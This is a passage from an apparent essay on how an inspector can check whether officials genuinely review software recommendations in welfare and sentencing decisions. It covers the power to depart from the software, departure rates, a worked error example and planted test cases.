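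- *Power to depart.* Almost every office will say that its officials are free to disagree with the software. The inspector can test this by comparing the work involved in each choice. If agreement takes one click and disagreement takes a two-page form, the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that officials will let more errors through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the software should carry no career cost when managers measure how many cases people finish. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Still, an official may be entirely free to disagree and never bother to.
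- *Rate of departure.* If officials have signed 60,000 recommendations without rejecting any, their review is probably nominal. But the software may simply be very good, and a manager who wants a better figure can tell officials to reject a few cases at random.

The rate of departure can mislead even an honest inspector. The reviewer in the earlier example overturned 15 wrong decisions and 28.5 correct ones, a departure rate of about 4.4%. A perfect reviewer would have overturned all 50 wrong decisions and no correct ones, a rate of 5%. The two rates are close, but the reviewer in the example caused a net increase of 13.5 errors.

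To tell them apart, the inspector could slip test cases with known answers into the officials' normal work. If she planted 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones, the reviewer in the example would catch about 30 of the wrong ones and overturn about three of the correct ones. Officials might learn to recognise the test cases, so these would have to look like ordinary files.

Planted cases work for welfare claims, where the law and the facts usually give a right answer. Nobody has a correct prison sentence to compare with the judge's, so in sentencing the inspector can check only that the judge read the file, heard the defendant and was free to ignore the software.
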